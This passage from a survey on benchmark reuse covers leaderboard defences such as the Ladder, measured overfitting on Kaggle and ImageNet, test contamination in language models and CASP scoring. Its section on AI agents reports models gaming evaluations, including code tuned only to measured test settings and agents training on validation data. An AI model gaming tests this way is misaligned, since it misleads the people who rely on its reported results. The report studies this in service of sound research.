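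For m questions and a permitted error τ, the holdout size must be on the order of (ln m / τ²) √B, ignoring smaller factors. The number of questions can therefore be exponential in the holdout size n, provided that the analyst overfits fewer than about n² times. However, answers may be wrong by about T, and the holdout eventually stops returning them. An organiser would also need each model's results on the training data.

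In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout removed the false 63% and reported accuracies within 4 points of the true values. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 attributes were truly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. But both runs used a lower threshold and error tolerance than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

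An organiser can also add independent noise to every score. The number of questions the test set can support then grows roughly with n², compared with n for exact scores. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can do much better for arbitrary questions. The Ladder avoids this limit by leaving most submissions unanswered, and Thresholdout avoids it by answering most questions from the training data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) recommends the Ladder for leaderboards because it is more accurate for that purpose.

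### A test on Alzheimer's data

Medical contests often have far fewer than 4,000 test items. DREAM, a consortium that runs prediction contests in biology and medicine, held one in which entrants used brain scans to predict scores on a memory and reasoning test. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* tests the Ladder on 628 cases from that contest, divided about equally into training, public and final sets. The researchers shuffled the test scores among patients so that the scans could no longer predict them and any apparent success had to be overfitting.

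In their first attack, the attacker submits a separate model for each of 300 measurements from the scans, then combines the measurements whose models got the best public scores. When the organiser publishes every score, the combined model's public error falls as the attacker adds measurements, while its final error rises. The Ladder withstood this attack even with a very lenient test for improvement. Once no new model beats the best score so far, the Ladder shows the same score for every model, so the attacker cannot tell which of the remaining measurements scored well.

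The second attack gets around this. The attacker notes which measurement produced the last new best score, adds it to every model, and tries all the others again alongside it. Each round adds one measurement that fits the public set by chance. In a simulated example with 120 cases and 1,000 measurements, ten rounds reduced the public error to about 0.4, while the true error was close to 1. Overfitting also grew with each round on the Alzheimer's data, though less under a stricter test for improvement.

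The simulated example has no submission limit, and ten rounds take nearly 10,000 submissions. The result shows that the Ladder cannot replace submission limits when the test set is small. It doesn't contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem, because with about 40 public cases the theorem's error bound would be too large to be meaningful.

As a remedy, the paper proposes LadderBoot, which draws random samples from the public cases, with repeats allowed, and publishes the average score over them. The resampling adds noise, so the score is imprecise with few samples but precise enough to help the attacker again with many. LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder in the paper's experiments, but its theoretical guarantee is no better. *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling* describes a related approach that protects a test set by answering questions from subsamples of it, without a separate mechanism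 such as the Ladder.

### Attacks that keep setting new bests

Hardt found a similar weakness in the Ladder on large test sets. Most contests include some easy items whose answers an attacker can know with near certainty. The attacker first answers these items wrongly, then corrects a few more with each submission while answering the rest at random. The corrections ensure that every submission beats the last by more than the margin, however the random answers score, so the Ladder keeps publishing scores that reveal how well those random answers did.

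A margin of about n^(−1/3) allows at most about n^(1/3) new bests. By the earlier formula, the random-vote attack on that many scores gains about √(n^(1/3)/n), which is again n^(−1/3). Hardt proves that an algorithm whose published scores stay close to the measured ones cannot have a smaller error, apart from slowly growing factors. This limit applies to both versions of the Ladder.

His alternative, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to the comparison with the previous best score and to the published score, which lowers the guaranteed error to about n^(−0.4). For 4,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed error falls from about 6 points to under 4. It would be under 2 if all entries were fixed in advance. Hardt suspects that an algorithm could match that bound without fixing entries in advance, but proving it would also solve a harder open problem about arbitrary questions.

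In his simulations, noise with three times the standard deviation of a random entry's score mostly neutralised the attack. For 4,000 items, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. By the same reasoning as above, 400 submissions would then produce a public score of about 53% instead of 60%. The attacker could get back to 60% with ten times as many submissions, so the noise slows the leak but doesn't stop it. Honest teams would also get scores that are often 2 or 3 points off.

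Leaderboards can also give much coarser feedback without much harm to the resulting models, at least when AI agents develop them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, from census data to language modelling. After each attempt, some agents saw their exact score, while others learned only whether they had beaten their previous best. The agents given less feedback did as well or better.

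With such sparse feedback, the counting argument gives a useful guarantee. An agent that makes up to 50 attempts and reaches its seventh improvement has seen one of about 14 million possible histories. With 5,000 test items, the measured accuracy of its best model is then within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, at 95% confidence for all seven improvements together. If the agent had seen only its first score, the margin would be 2.4 points. The 4.7-point margin is much tighter than Blum and Hardt's general guarantee, mainly because the experiment allows so few attempts and improvements.

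### Several rankings at once

AI benchmarks often report results on many tasks and let users decide how much weight to give each one. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this weakens the Ladder's protection. New bests soon become rare in a single ranking, but with several tasks, a model that is mediocre overall can still be the best under some set of weights. Far more submissions therefore produce feedback.

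To track the best model correctly under every possible weighting of a fixed number of tasks, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it does for the Ladder. If the number of tasks itself grows in proportion to log k, the test set has to grow with √k, the same rate as for answering arbitrary questions about the data. The Frontier Ladder algorithm comes close to these limits by adding noise and storing a new result only if it clearly improves the best value under some weighting.

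To test the effect, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. As random guesses, they submitted up to 32,768 programs that each sent every question at random to one of two real models, and they combined the programs by majority vote. In one condition, they saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new best. In the other, they saw the per-task results of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks.

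| Average over four benchmarks | Only new overall bests shown | Results by task shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and fresh items (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| First on the reused items but not on fresh ones | 49% of trials | 95% of trials |

On the HELM Lite benchmark, the rate of false winners rose from under 1% to 99%. Showing only new best scores did not prevent false winners on every benchmark. On LiveBench, the attack still produced one in 76% of trials. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Few developers would submit thousands of random combinations, but many look at results by task before deciding what to work on.

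### Why organisers rarely use these defences

Blum and Hardt wrote in 2015 that it would be interesting to try the Ladder in a real contest. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) still lists it as an alternative to current leaderboard practice. There is no sign that Kaggle or any other large platform used the Ladder or a reusable holdout in 2025 or 2026. Sculley and colleagues, who work at Kaggle, describe other safeguards, such as hiding the test data, running entrants' code in isolation and testing on data from after the deadline. They think the most important danger is leakage, where test data or hints about it reach entrants directly.

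Nobody seems to have asked organisers why they don't use these methods, but the research suggests several reasons. The simplest is that a private test set already protects the prize. An inflated public score misleads other entrants for a few weeks but doesn't count towards the final result. The defences also give honest teams fewer or less accurate scores throughout the competition, and their guarantees are weak for test sets of ordinary size. The original Ladder works only for metrics that average a bounded error over items, although the DREAM researchers have extended it to other metrics.

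Organisers may also see little need to slow the leak. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle contests. Hardt now writes that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and model rankings still held up surprisingly well.

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old best, and ignore smaller differences, are in effect already following the Ladder. Another, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful methods are simple enough to describe in very few words, which leaves little room for the chance features of a test set. In their experiment, a fresh agent given only the training data and a 32-token summary of a strategy could largely reproduce the original agent's result. When they gave agents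 access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 intermediate models scored over 10% better on those data than on fresh data. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the summary.

Both explanations depend on how people behave, and neither would protect a leaderboard from someone who set out to exploit it. A private test set also stops protecting the result if the organiser keeps reporting scores on it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With only 100 tasks, the bound at the start of this section would allow an error of 25 points even if the entrants had fixed all 10,000 entries in advance.

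## How much overfitting has been measured

Most measurements of contests between people show only a small gap between public and private scores. For example, the two scores nearly matched in a Kaggle contest on predicting voting outcomes, which had about 35,000 submissions and 250,000 public test items. The formula for the random-vote attack gives a possible inflation in accuracy of about 12 points for that many submissions and yes-or-no questions. The evidence on language models and AI agents is more mixed.

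### Public and private scores on Kaggle

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private leaderboards of 120 Kaggle contests. If the organisers split the test set between the two at random, neither part should be systematically harder, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones suggest overfitting.

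The study covers classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. The 34 that used accuracy as the metric allowed the most detailed analysis. In 33 of them, private accuracy rose almost exactly in step with public accuracy across all submissions. If entrants had mostly been fitting the public items, private accuracy would have levelled off while public accuracy kept rising.

Roelofs and colleagues then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four largest contests, public and private accuracy differed by about one point. Public accuracy was higher in a contest on insurance purchases. Private accuracy was higher in one on speech recognition, even though entrants had made 24,263 submissions, which were scored on only 3,171 public items. There could still be some overfitting in the speech contest if its public items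 were harder than its private ones.

The third test measured how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which is consistent with overfitting. But the test can detect very small effects. In the insurance contest, which had nearly 200,000 test items, chance differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.24 points, so a one-point gap is clear evidence of a real effect. Many entrants also use the same software, so one chance gap can show up in thousands of similar submissions. A reviewer of *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* suggested the more precise conclusion that there is strong evidence of overfitting, but that it is mild.

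Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps. Three had very few items in either the public or the private part of the test set, with 90 public items in one contest and 100 and 209 private items in the other two. At 80% accuracy, a score on 90 items has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points from chance alone. In the fourth, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the two parts were not random samples of the same data. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

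Setting aside the brain-recording contest is debatable. Another reviewer pointed out that its organisers had good reason to keep each person's recordings together, because a useful system has to work on people it has never seen. A random split would have put the same person's recordings in both the training and test data, making the methods look better than they were. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is particularly troublesome when the data are almost random samples. The study therefore gives good evidence about randomly split contests, but much less about those that imitate real use.

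It also leaves out forecasting, including contests like M5, where many teams tuned a sales multiplier on the public leaderboard and then fell far down the private one. A single multiplier can fit only the overall level of sales in the public period, not the quirks of thousands of separate products. A contest can therefore score a huge number of forecasts and still provide only one month's evidence about the right multiplier, just as 4,000 brain recordings can come from only seven people.

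### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Public benchmarks usually have no private half, so researchers have to collect a fresh sample. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*) did this for two labelled image sets that the field had used heavily for almost ten years. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, they gathered 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. For CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of tiny images, they gathered 2,000.

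Every model they tested did worse on the new images. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

An 11-point drop looks like severe overfitting, but it could have other causes. Recht and colleagues split the difference in error between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

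L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_D is a model's true error on the kind of data the old images came from, and L_D′ is its true error on the kind the new ones came from. The first difference is the effect of adaptive reuse, and the second is the effect of a change in the data. The third comes from chance in drawing the new sample. For 10,000 images it is about one percentage point at most, which is too small to explain the drop.

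Comparing many models helps to separate the other two. The newer, more accurate models came after more years of tuning on the same images. If tuning had caused the drop, these models should have lost the most, and their lead over older ones should have shrunk. Instead, the lead grew slightly. On ImageNet, the results fit the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 60% on the old images would be expected to score 46.4% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would be expected to score 68.6%, so a 20-point lead would grow to 22.2 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope was even steeper, at 1.69.

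Recht and colleagues also showed that a small change in the data could cause a drop of this size. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all containing correctly labelled photographs from the same source. The versions differed in how many workers had agreed that each picture showed its category. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set for the version with the most agreement, and 12 points lower for the version that most closely matched the original level of agreement.

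They could not identify what made the matched version harder. Its average agreement was 73%, against 71% for the original images, so by that measure it should have been slightly easier. But agreement among ten or so workers is a rough guide to difficulty, and two sets of images with similar agreement can still differ in other ways.

The experiment does not rule out all overfitting. Recht and colleagues note that reuse might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Harder images can also produce a slope above 1 by themselves, which could hide a small amount of overfitting among the newest models. In their simple illustrative model, each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all images became harder by the same amount, every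 classifier would lose the same amount on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy). By the figures in the table, AlexNet lost 0.31 on this scale and PNASNet lost 0.36. If PNASNet had lost only 0.31, it would have scored about 74% instead of 72%. Overfitting could therefore account for a point or two of its 11-point drop, but so could a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

### Why reuse did so little damage

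One explanation is that models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

If a test set happens to contain many easy pictures, the scores of similar models rise together, and no model gains much on the others. On 50,000 images, the chance error in the difference between two equally accurate models has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points if they disagree on 38% of images, but only 0.17 if they disagree on 15%. A thousand similar models are also less likely to include one with an unusually lucky score than a thousand different ones. Mania and colleagues calculate that this similarity lets about four times as many ImageNet models share a test set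 with the same statistical guarantee, assuming that researchers chose the models in advance. When researchers choose models based on earlier scores, Mania and colleagues prove a better guarantee only if all the models that could have been tested are similar enough.

Scores are also harder to inflate when questions have more possible answers, because learning that an answer is wrong reveals less. It gives away the right answer to a yes-or-no question but rules out only one option on a question with 1,000. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that, for an attacker who starts with no idea of the answers, the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Real attackers can do better by using an existing model to narrow down the plausible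 answers. Even so, the paper's best attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 points with 5,000 submissions, while the random-vote attack would gain about 10 points on a yes-or-no test with as many questions.

This cannot be the main explanation on Kaggle, because 40 of the 120 contests used AUC, a metric normally used for yes-or-no questions, and they showed the same overall pattern. The entrants' goal probably matters more there, since they are trying to build good models and not to extract the labels. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers consider only a narrow range of models, trained by similar methods on the same data, and discard any that fit the training data badly. Perhaps few models in that range have test scores far from their true accuracy. This is compatible with the previous section's suggestions that researchers ignore small improvements and that successful methods can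 be described in a few words. All these explanations depend on people continuing to work in the usual way.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt concludes from these results that accuracy figures often fail to carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that the order of the models usually does. He therefore calls model rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its creators made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. When researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

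The argument is strongest for models that are far apart. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested had original accuracies from 21% to 83%, so only a very large disturbance could have scrambled their overall order. At the top, where contests award prizes, the first-place model fell to third on the new test and the fourth-place model rose to first. Those two models' new scores were the same to one decimal place, which is too close to tell which was better. A benchmark can therefore track a decade of progress well and still be a poor way to choose between two leading models.

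Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a ranking supports a claim about only one learning problem unless researchers add further assumptions. To conclude that a model is better at classifying images in general, researchers need reason to think that the benchmark represents that task well and that other reasonable versions of the benchmark would give similar results. To recommend one weather model over another to a government, they also need to show that the scores reflect the consequences of the government's decisions. ImageNot provides some evidence for the first kind of claim but none for the second.

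A stable ranking across datasets doesn't rule out metric gaming, because a model that exploits a faulty metric will score well on every dataset that uses it.

Hardt doubts that the old stability extends to today's language models. Many of their benchmarks combine scores on many tasks, and the combined order of two models can depend on which other models take part. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A wins with a total of 4 to B's 5. If two weak models join and come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B wins.

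### Test items in the training data

Language models create a second problem for the ranking argument, because the enormous amount of text they learn from may include the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect on GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems released in 2021. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

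"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" gives more evidence than most studies that its new problems are no harder than the old ones in GSM8k. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Two language models released before GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

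Some later models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8k, with accuracy falling by up to 8%. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems word for word tended to show larger drops, but this explained only about a third of the variation. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed almost no drop.

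Zhang and colleagues give two possible reasons for this. The developers of the leading models may have removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only the largest. Even models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

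These findings describe models that newer ones have replaced. By June 2024 the leading models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8k, so repeating the comparison with school arithmetic would reveal little about current models. But test items can still reach models by the same routes, several of which *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. Developers often remove exact copies of test items from the training data, but this misses paraphrases and can miss datasets derived from the benchmark.

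### Practice for the test task

Training on the kind of task in a test can also raise a model's score, even if the model has seen none of the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this can make rankings misleading, since a model may lead only because it had more of this training. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crams for an exam and beats a better student who didn't.

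A replication like GSM1k cannot detect this, because the practice helps just as much on new problems of the same type. The measured error and the true error on that type of problem agree, so the model has not overfitted in the sense used earlier. Whether its score is misleading depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The practice is useful to users who want a model for exactly this task, but anyone who reads the score as a sign of general ability will overestimate that ability. For example, the model trained on Chatbot Arena prompts improved greatly on similar prompts but little elsewhere.

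As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), this makes comparisons more consistent, but the result depends on the training data. On reasoning tasks, the same model can score very differently after training on different datasets. Some benchmarks also come with unsuitable training data, such as MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge whose training data mainly cover reading comprehension. The paper therefore proposes a way to prepare models that needs no separate training set.

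### AI agents on Kaggle tasks

AI agents write and run code to develop models, and they can keep trying new versions for days. Researchers often test them on MLE-bench, a fixed benchmark built from 75 past Kaggle contests. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that MLE-bench divides each contest's original training data into new training and test sets, then compares the agent's score with the human leaderboard.

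That comparison can overstate the agents' performance. *KompeteAI* (2025), which introduces an agent system of that name, also submitted the work of several agents to the real Kaggle contests and found that all the comparable systems won medals more often on MLE-bench than on Kaggle. The difference may not be due to overfitting, because the human entrants earned their scores on Kaggle's own test set, which may be harder than a sample of the training data.

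Earlier work by Toledo and colleagues suggested that agents also overfit during their search. Agents choose their final entry by its score on validation data, which they hold out from the training data. When the researchers chose it by its test score instead, the share of attempts that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain would occur without overfitting, because choosing by test score favors entries that scored well on the test by chance.

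In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated the rest of the gap on 30 of the MLE-bench contests. They first let agents make their own validation splits and report their own scores, as in earlier systems. On a scale where 100 means beating every human entrant, the agents' average position was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours.

The researchers then took over evaluation from the agents. They gave the agents 80% of the labelled data for training, scored every attempt on a fixed 10% whose labels the agents could not see, and kept the last 10% for choosing the final entry. With this arrangement, the average position was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours.

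Choosing the final entry on the unused 10% of the data made very little difference, though it should have worked much better if the agents had been overfitting to the 10% used to score their attempts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused most of the earlier trouble. An agent that makes a new split for each attempt can get a lucky one, and a bug in its scoring code can give a bad model a perfect score that no later attempt can beat. The researchers add that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

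Bertran and colleagues reached a similar result on their eight tasks. Their agents had neutral instructions and could not see the validation data, but they saw an exact score after every attempt, for up to several hundred attempts. Their scores on the validation data stayed close to those on fresh data throughout. The large gaps reported earlier came from agents that could see the validation data and also had more aggressive instructions. In several of those tasks, the researchers had also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. Many of these agents trained their models on the validation items.

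Small errors can still affect many individual decisions. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a small language model improve a program that predicts types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, and the system tested them all on the same 2,000 or 10,000 items. Under the worst of the usual acceptance rules, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 fresh items.

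Sun and colleagues eliminated these false improvements with a rule under which the model sees only which change was accepted, if any. The rule also requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. By their formula, in round 100 after five accepted changes, a new version that differs from the old one on 10% of 10,000 items would need to be about 3 points better for the rule to detect the improvement reliably. But the final programs were no better than those from the best competing rules, with accuracies within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On this task, false improvements made the record of progress unreliable but did little harm to final accuracy.

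The clearest recent failures come from tests with only a few cases that a program can recognise. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, speed up 22 programs for graphics chips. The models received speed measurements for their code on a few settings and kept each version that improved the score. Gallego asked for code that would work on any setting and did not tell the models to exploit the test. Of the 53 resulting programs that ran at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 did not show a similar gain on a setting the models could not test.

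In nine of the 16, the model had tuned the code for the measured settings and neglected the others. One program by Claude ran 8.1 times as fast as the original when one parameter was 2, as in every measured case, but 10% slower when it was 3. In two others, the code for the unmeasured case gave wrong answers. Two of the 16 were harmless, because the original program was already close to the chip's limit on the new setting.

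The 30% failure rate is not directly comparable with the small gaps on Kaggle. Gallego deliberately chose new settings that differed from the measured ones, so part of each drop reflects a change in the data. The models could also write code that checks which test case it is running and treats that case specially, which is difficult in an ordinary Kaggle contest. Four more programs passed the final test with code written for the supposedly unseen setting, because the task descriptions had included it by mistake. When Gallego removed the setting from the descriptions and reran those tasks, the models no longer wrote such code.

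## How assessors change the metric, and what it costs

Using new proteins in every round does not protect CASP against a faulty metric, so its assessors have had to change the metrics. Most changes addressed a particular weakness, but they also made rounds harder to compare and gave assessors more decisions to make after entries were submitted.

### Looking beyond alpha carbons

The organisers added the stricter GDT_HA in 2006 to detect small improvements in models that were already good. Moult and colleagues describe two other measures that assessors introduced in the same round. Randy Read tested whether models could help solve crystal structures by molecular replacement, and Torsten Schwede scored how well models preserved hydrogen bonds, the weak links that hold a protein's helices and sheets together.

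Neil Clarke, who assessed models of proteins that had no usable template, compared GDT_TS with a ranking by eye. GDT_TS worked for shortlisting models, but assessors still had to look at them to rank them. Clarke also worked out how far down the GDT_TS list an assessor needed to look.

In 2008, assessors tried to put more of that visual judgement into numbers. *The other 90% of the protein* gives half the weight to GDT and half to the average of six new measures. Two of them check whether a model looks like a real protein, without using the experimental structure. These are MolProbity and a score for clashes, bond lengths, bond angles and backbone twists. The other four compare the model with the experimental structure on main-chain hydrogen bonds, side-chain hydrogen bonds, the positions of side-chain ends, and side-chain conformations. The assessors applied all six only to models with above-average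 GDT. Otherwise, a model with realistic geometry but the wrong fold could have done well on the first two.

A participant in the 2008 round noticed a cruder fault. When a team submitted a model in several segments, the results table added up the segments' GDT scores. Each segment was superposed on the target separately, so a team could in principle submit every helix and strand as its own segment and approach a perfect total without knowing how they fitted together. One entry's two segments scored 37.64 and 16.38, and the total of 54.02 was the highest for that target. When the participant counted only the best segment of each model, the top ten changed slightly. More measures would not have fixed this, because the fault was in adding the segments' scores together.

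### Scoring without a superposition

GDT tries many superpositions, but each one moves the whole model as a rigid piece, so a wrong angle between two good domains can halve the score. lDDT avoids this because it needs no superposition. Hovan, Oleinikovas and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the model refinement category in CASP12*, describe the calculation:

1. Find the pairs that lie within 15 Å of each other.
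2. For each pair, take the difference between its distance in the model and its distance in the experimental structure.
3. Calculate the share of differences below 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and average the four shares.

If two atoms are 10 Å apart in the experiment and 11.5 Å apart in the model, the 1.5 Å difference is within two of the four thresholds, so the pair earns half credit. When a model joins two perfect domains at the wrong angle, only the atom pairs that span the two domains lose credit.

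Assessors adopted two other local scores. CAD compares the areas over which residues touch. SphereGrinder takes the atoms within 6 Å of each alpha carbon, superimposes each sphere separately, and reports how many spheres fit well.

These scores have the opposite weakness to GDT. They use only short distances, so they barely change when a prediction arranges a protein's domains wrongly, even though the protein's function may depend on that arrangement. Assessors therefore combined the two kinds of score.

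### The formula of 2016

Progress on proteins with known relatives had been so slow that CASP appointed no independent assessor for them in 2016. Staff and organisers did the work themselves, and found the first clear improvement in years. Kryshtafovych, Monastyrskyy and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the template‐based modeling in CASP12*, ranked groups by

S = (1/3) z(GDT_HA) + (1/9) [z(lDDT) + z(CAD) + z(SphereGrinder)] + (1/3) z(ASE),

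where each z is the group's z-score on that measure, with negative values set to zero. The first third rewards the overall fold and the second rewards local detail. The last third is for ASE, the accuracy of self-estimates. Teams had to state how far they thought each atom was from its true position, and ASE measures how well those statements matched the real errors. A biologist needs this information to know which parts of a model to trust.

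A team that gave no error estimates got zero for the last part. A team with z-scores of 1.5 on all four structural measures but no error estimates therefore got a total of 1.0, the same as a team with 1.0 on everything.

Three of the four leading groups in 2016, McGuffin, VoroMQA-select and ProQ2, worked largely by estimating the accuracy of other teams' server models, picking the best and refining it. A formula that gives a third of its weight to error estimates should suit them. But choosing good models also raises the structural scores, so these groups' success doesn't show how much the formula helped them.

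The ASE term also created a possible loophole. A team can get a good ASE score by correctly reporting that its model is bad, and the formula gives z(ASE) the same weight as z(GDT_HA). Croll and colleagues, who reused the formula in 2018, therefore recalculated the ranking without ASE to see whether large error estimates had helped poor models.

| Place in 2018 | With ASE | Without ASE |
|---|---|---|
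| 1 | Zhang | A7D |
| 2 | Seok-refine | Zhang |
| 3 | Zhang-Server | MULTICOM |
| 4 | A7D | Seok-refine |
| 5 | QUARK | McGuffin |

The assessors concluded that declaring large errors did not dramatically raise the scores of inaccurate models. They defended the scoring term by arguing that knowing how far to trust a model is nearly as important as the model itself. This is reasonable, since a true warning about a bad model is useful. A team would be gaming the metric if it submitted a poor model with predictable errors instead of a better one whose errors it could not predict, but nothing suggests that any team did this.

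The term did decide first place, though, probably because of unclear instructions. They allowed A7D to estimate its errors relative to the whole chain, and it may have missed the top position in the main ranking as a result.

Since 2022, teams have had to submit a predicted lDDT instead of a distance in ångströms. lDDT involves no superposition, so teams no longer have to guess which one the assessors will use. QSE, the measure that replaced ASE, compares the predicted lDDT with the real one.

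### Adding geometry

After finding that models with badly twisted bonds could lead the field, Croll and colleagues proposed a formula that takes geometry into account:

S = (1/4) [z(GDT_HA) + z(ASE)] + (1/8) [z(backbone angles) + z(clashes)] + (1/16) [z(side-chain angles) + z(lDDT) + z(CAD) + z(SphereGrinder)].

The assessors included clashes (overlapping atoms) because these strongly affect a model's quality and the other measures miss them. The angle scores also reduce the role of luck. The experiment captures a flexible part in only one of its positions, and a model gets a better distance score if it happens to match that position, whereas the local angles are much the same in every position.

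The weights keep angles from dominating, because a score based only on torsion angles barely distinguishes one long helix from a bundle of helices. But a long helix could still do well on backbone angles and clashes, and on ASE too if the team reported that most of the atoms were misplaced. Those three terms carry half the weight. On a hard target, a z-score of 1.0 on each would give the wrong fold 0.5 points, and the floor at zero would prevent deductions on the rest. A correct but undistinguished model with 0.4 on every measure would score only 0.4. This example is hypothetical, and no team is known to have tried it, but it shows that a composite can reward a model that fails on the most important measure.

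By 2024, the assessors were using nine measures. Yuan and colleagues examined how the available scores rose and fell together, sorted them into groups on that basis, and chose representatives:

S = (1/6) [z(GDT_HA) + z(QSE) + z(reLLG)] + (1/8) [z(SphereGrinder) + z(CAD)] + (1/16) [z(lDDT) + z(GDC_SC) + z(AL0_P) + z(MolProbity)].

GDC_SC measures the positions of side-chain atoms, and AL0_P is the share of residues that line up with the right partner in the experimental structure. reLLG estimates how useful a model would be for molecular replacement. Read's special test of 2006 thus came to count for a sixth of the main ranking.

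The table groups the measures by what they check and gives each group's percentage of the weight. Some columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | 2008, full-model ranking | 2016 and 2018 | Proposed after 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone after superposition | 50 | 33 | 25 | 23 |
| Local distances and contacts | 0 | 33 | 19 | 31 |
| Hydrogen bonds | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side chains and torsion angles | 17 | 0 | 19 | 6 |
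| Physical plausibility | 17 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| Self-estimated accuracy | 0 | 33 | 25 | 17 |
| Crystallographic usefulness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The assessors made two other changes in 2024 that affect scores as much as the weights do. If a protein had several experimental conformations that differed by more than 1 Å, they compared each model with all of them and kept the best score. This would have helped the teams that modelled the closed form of T0999-D2 in 2018, if someone had also supplied the closed structure. The assessors also divided each target's weight equally among its evaluation units. Two large targets with similar structures had the most units and would otherwise have counted several times.

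### Do more measures make a score harder to game?

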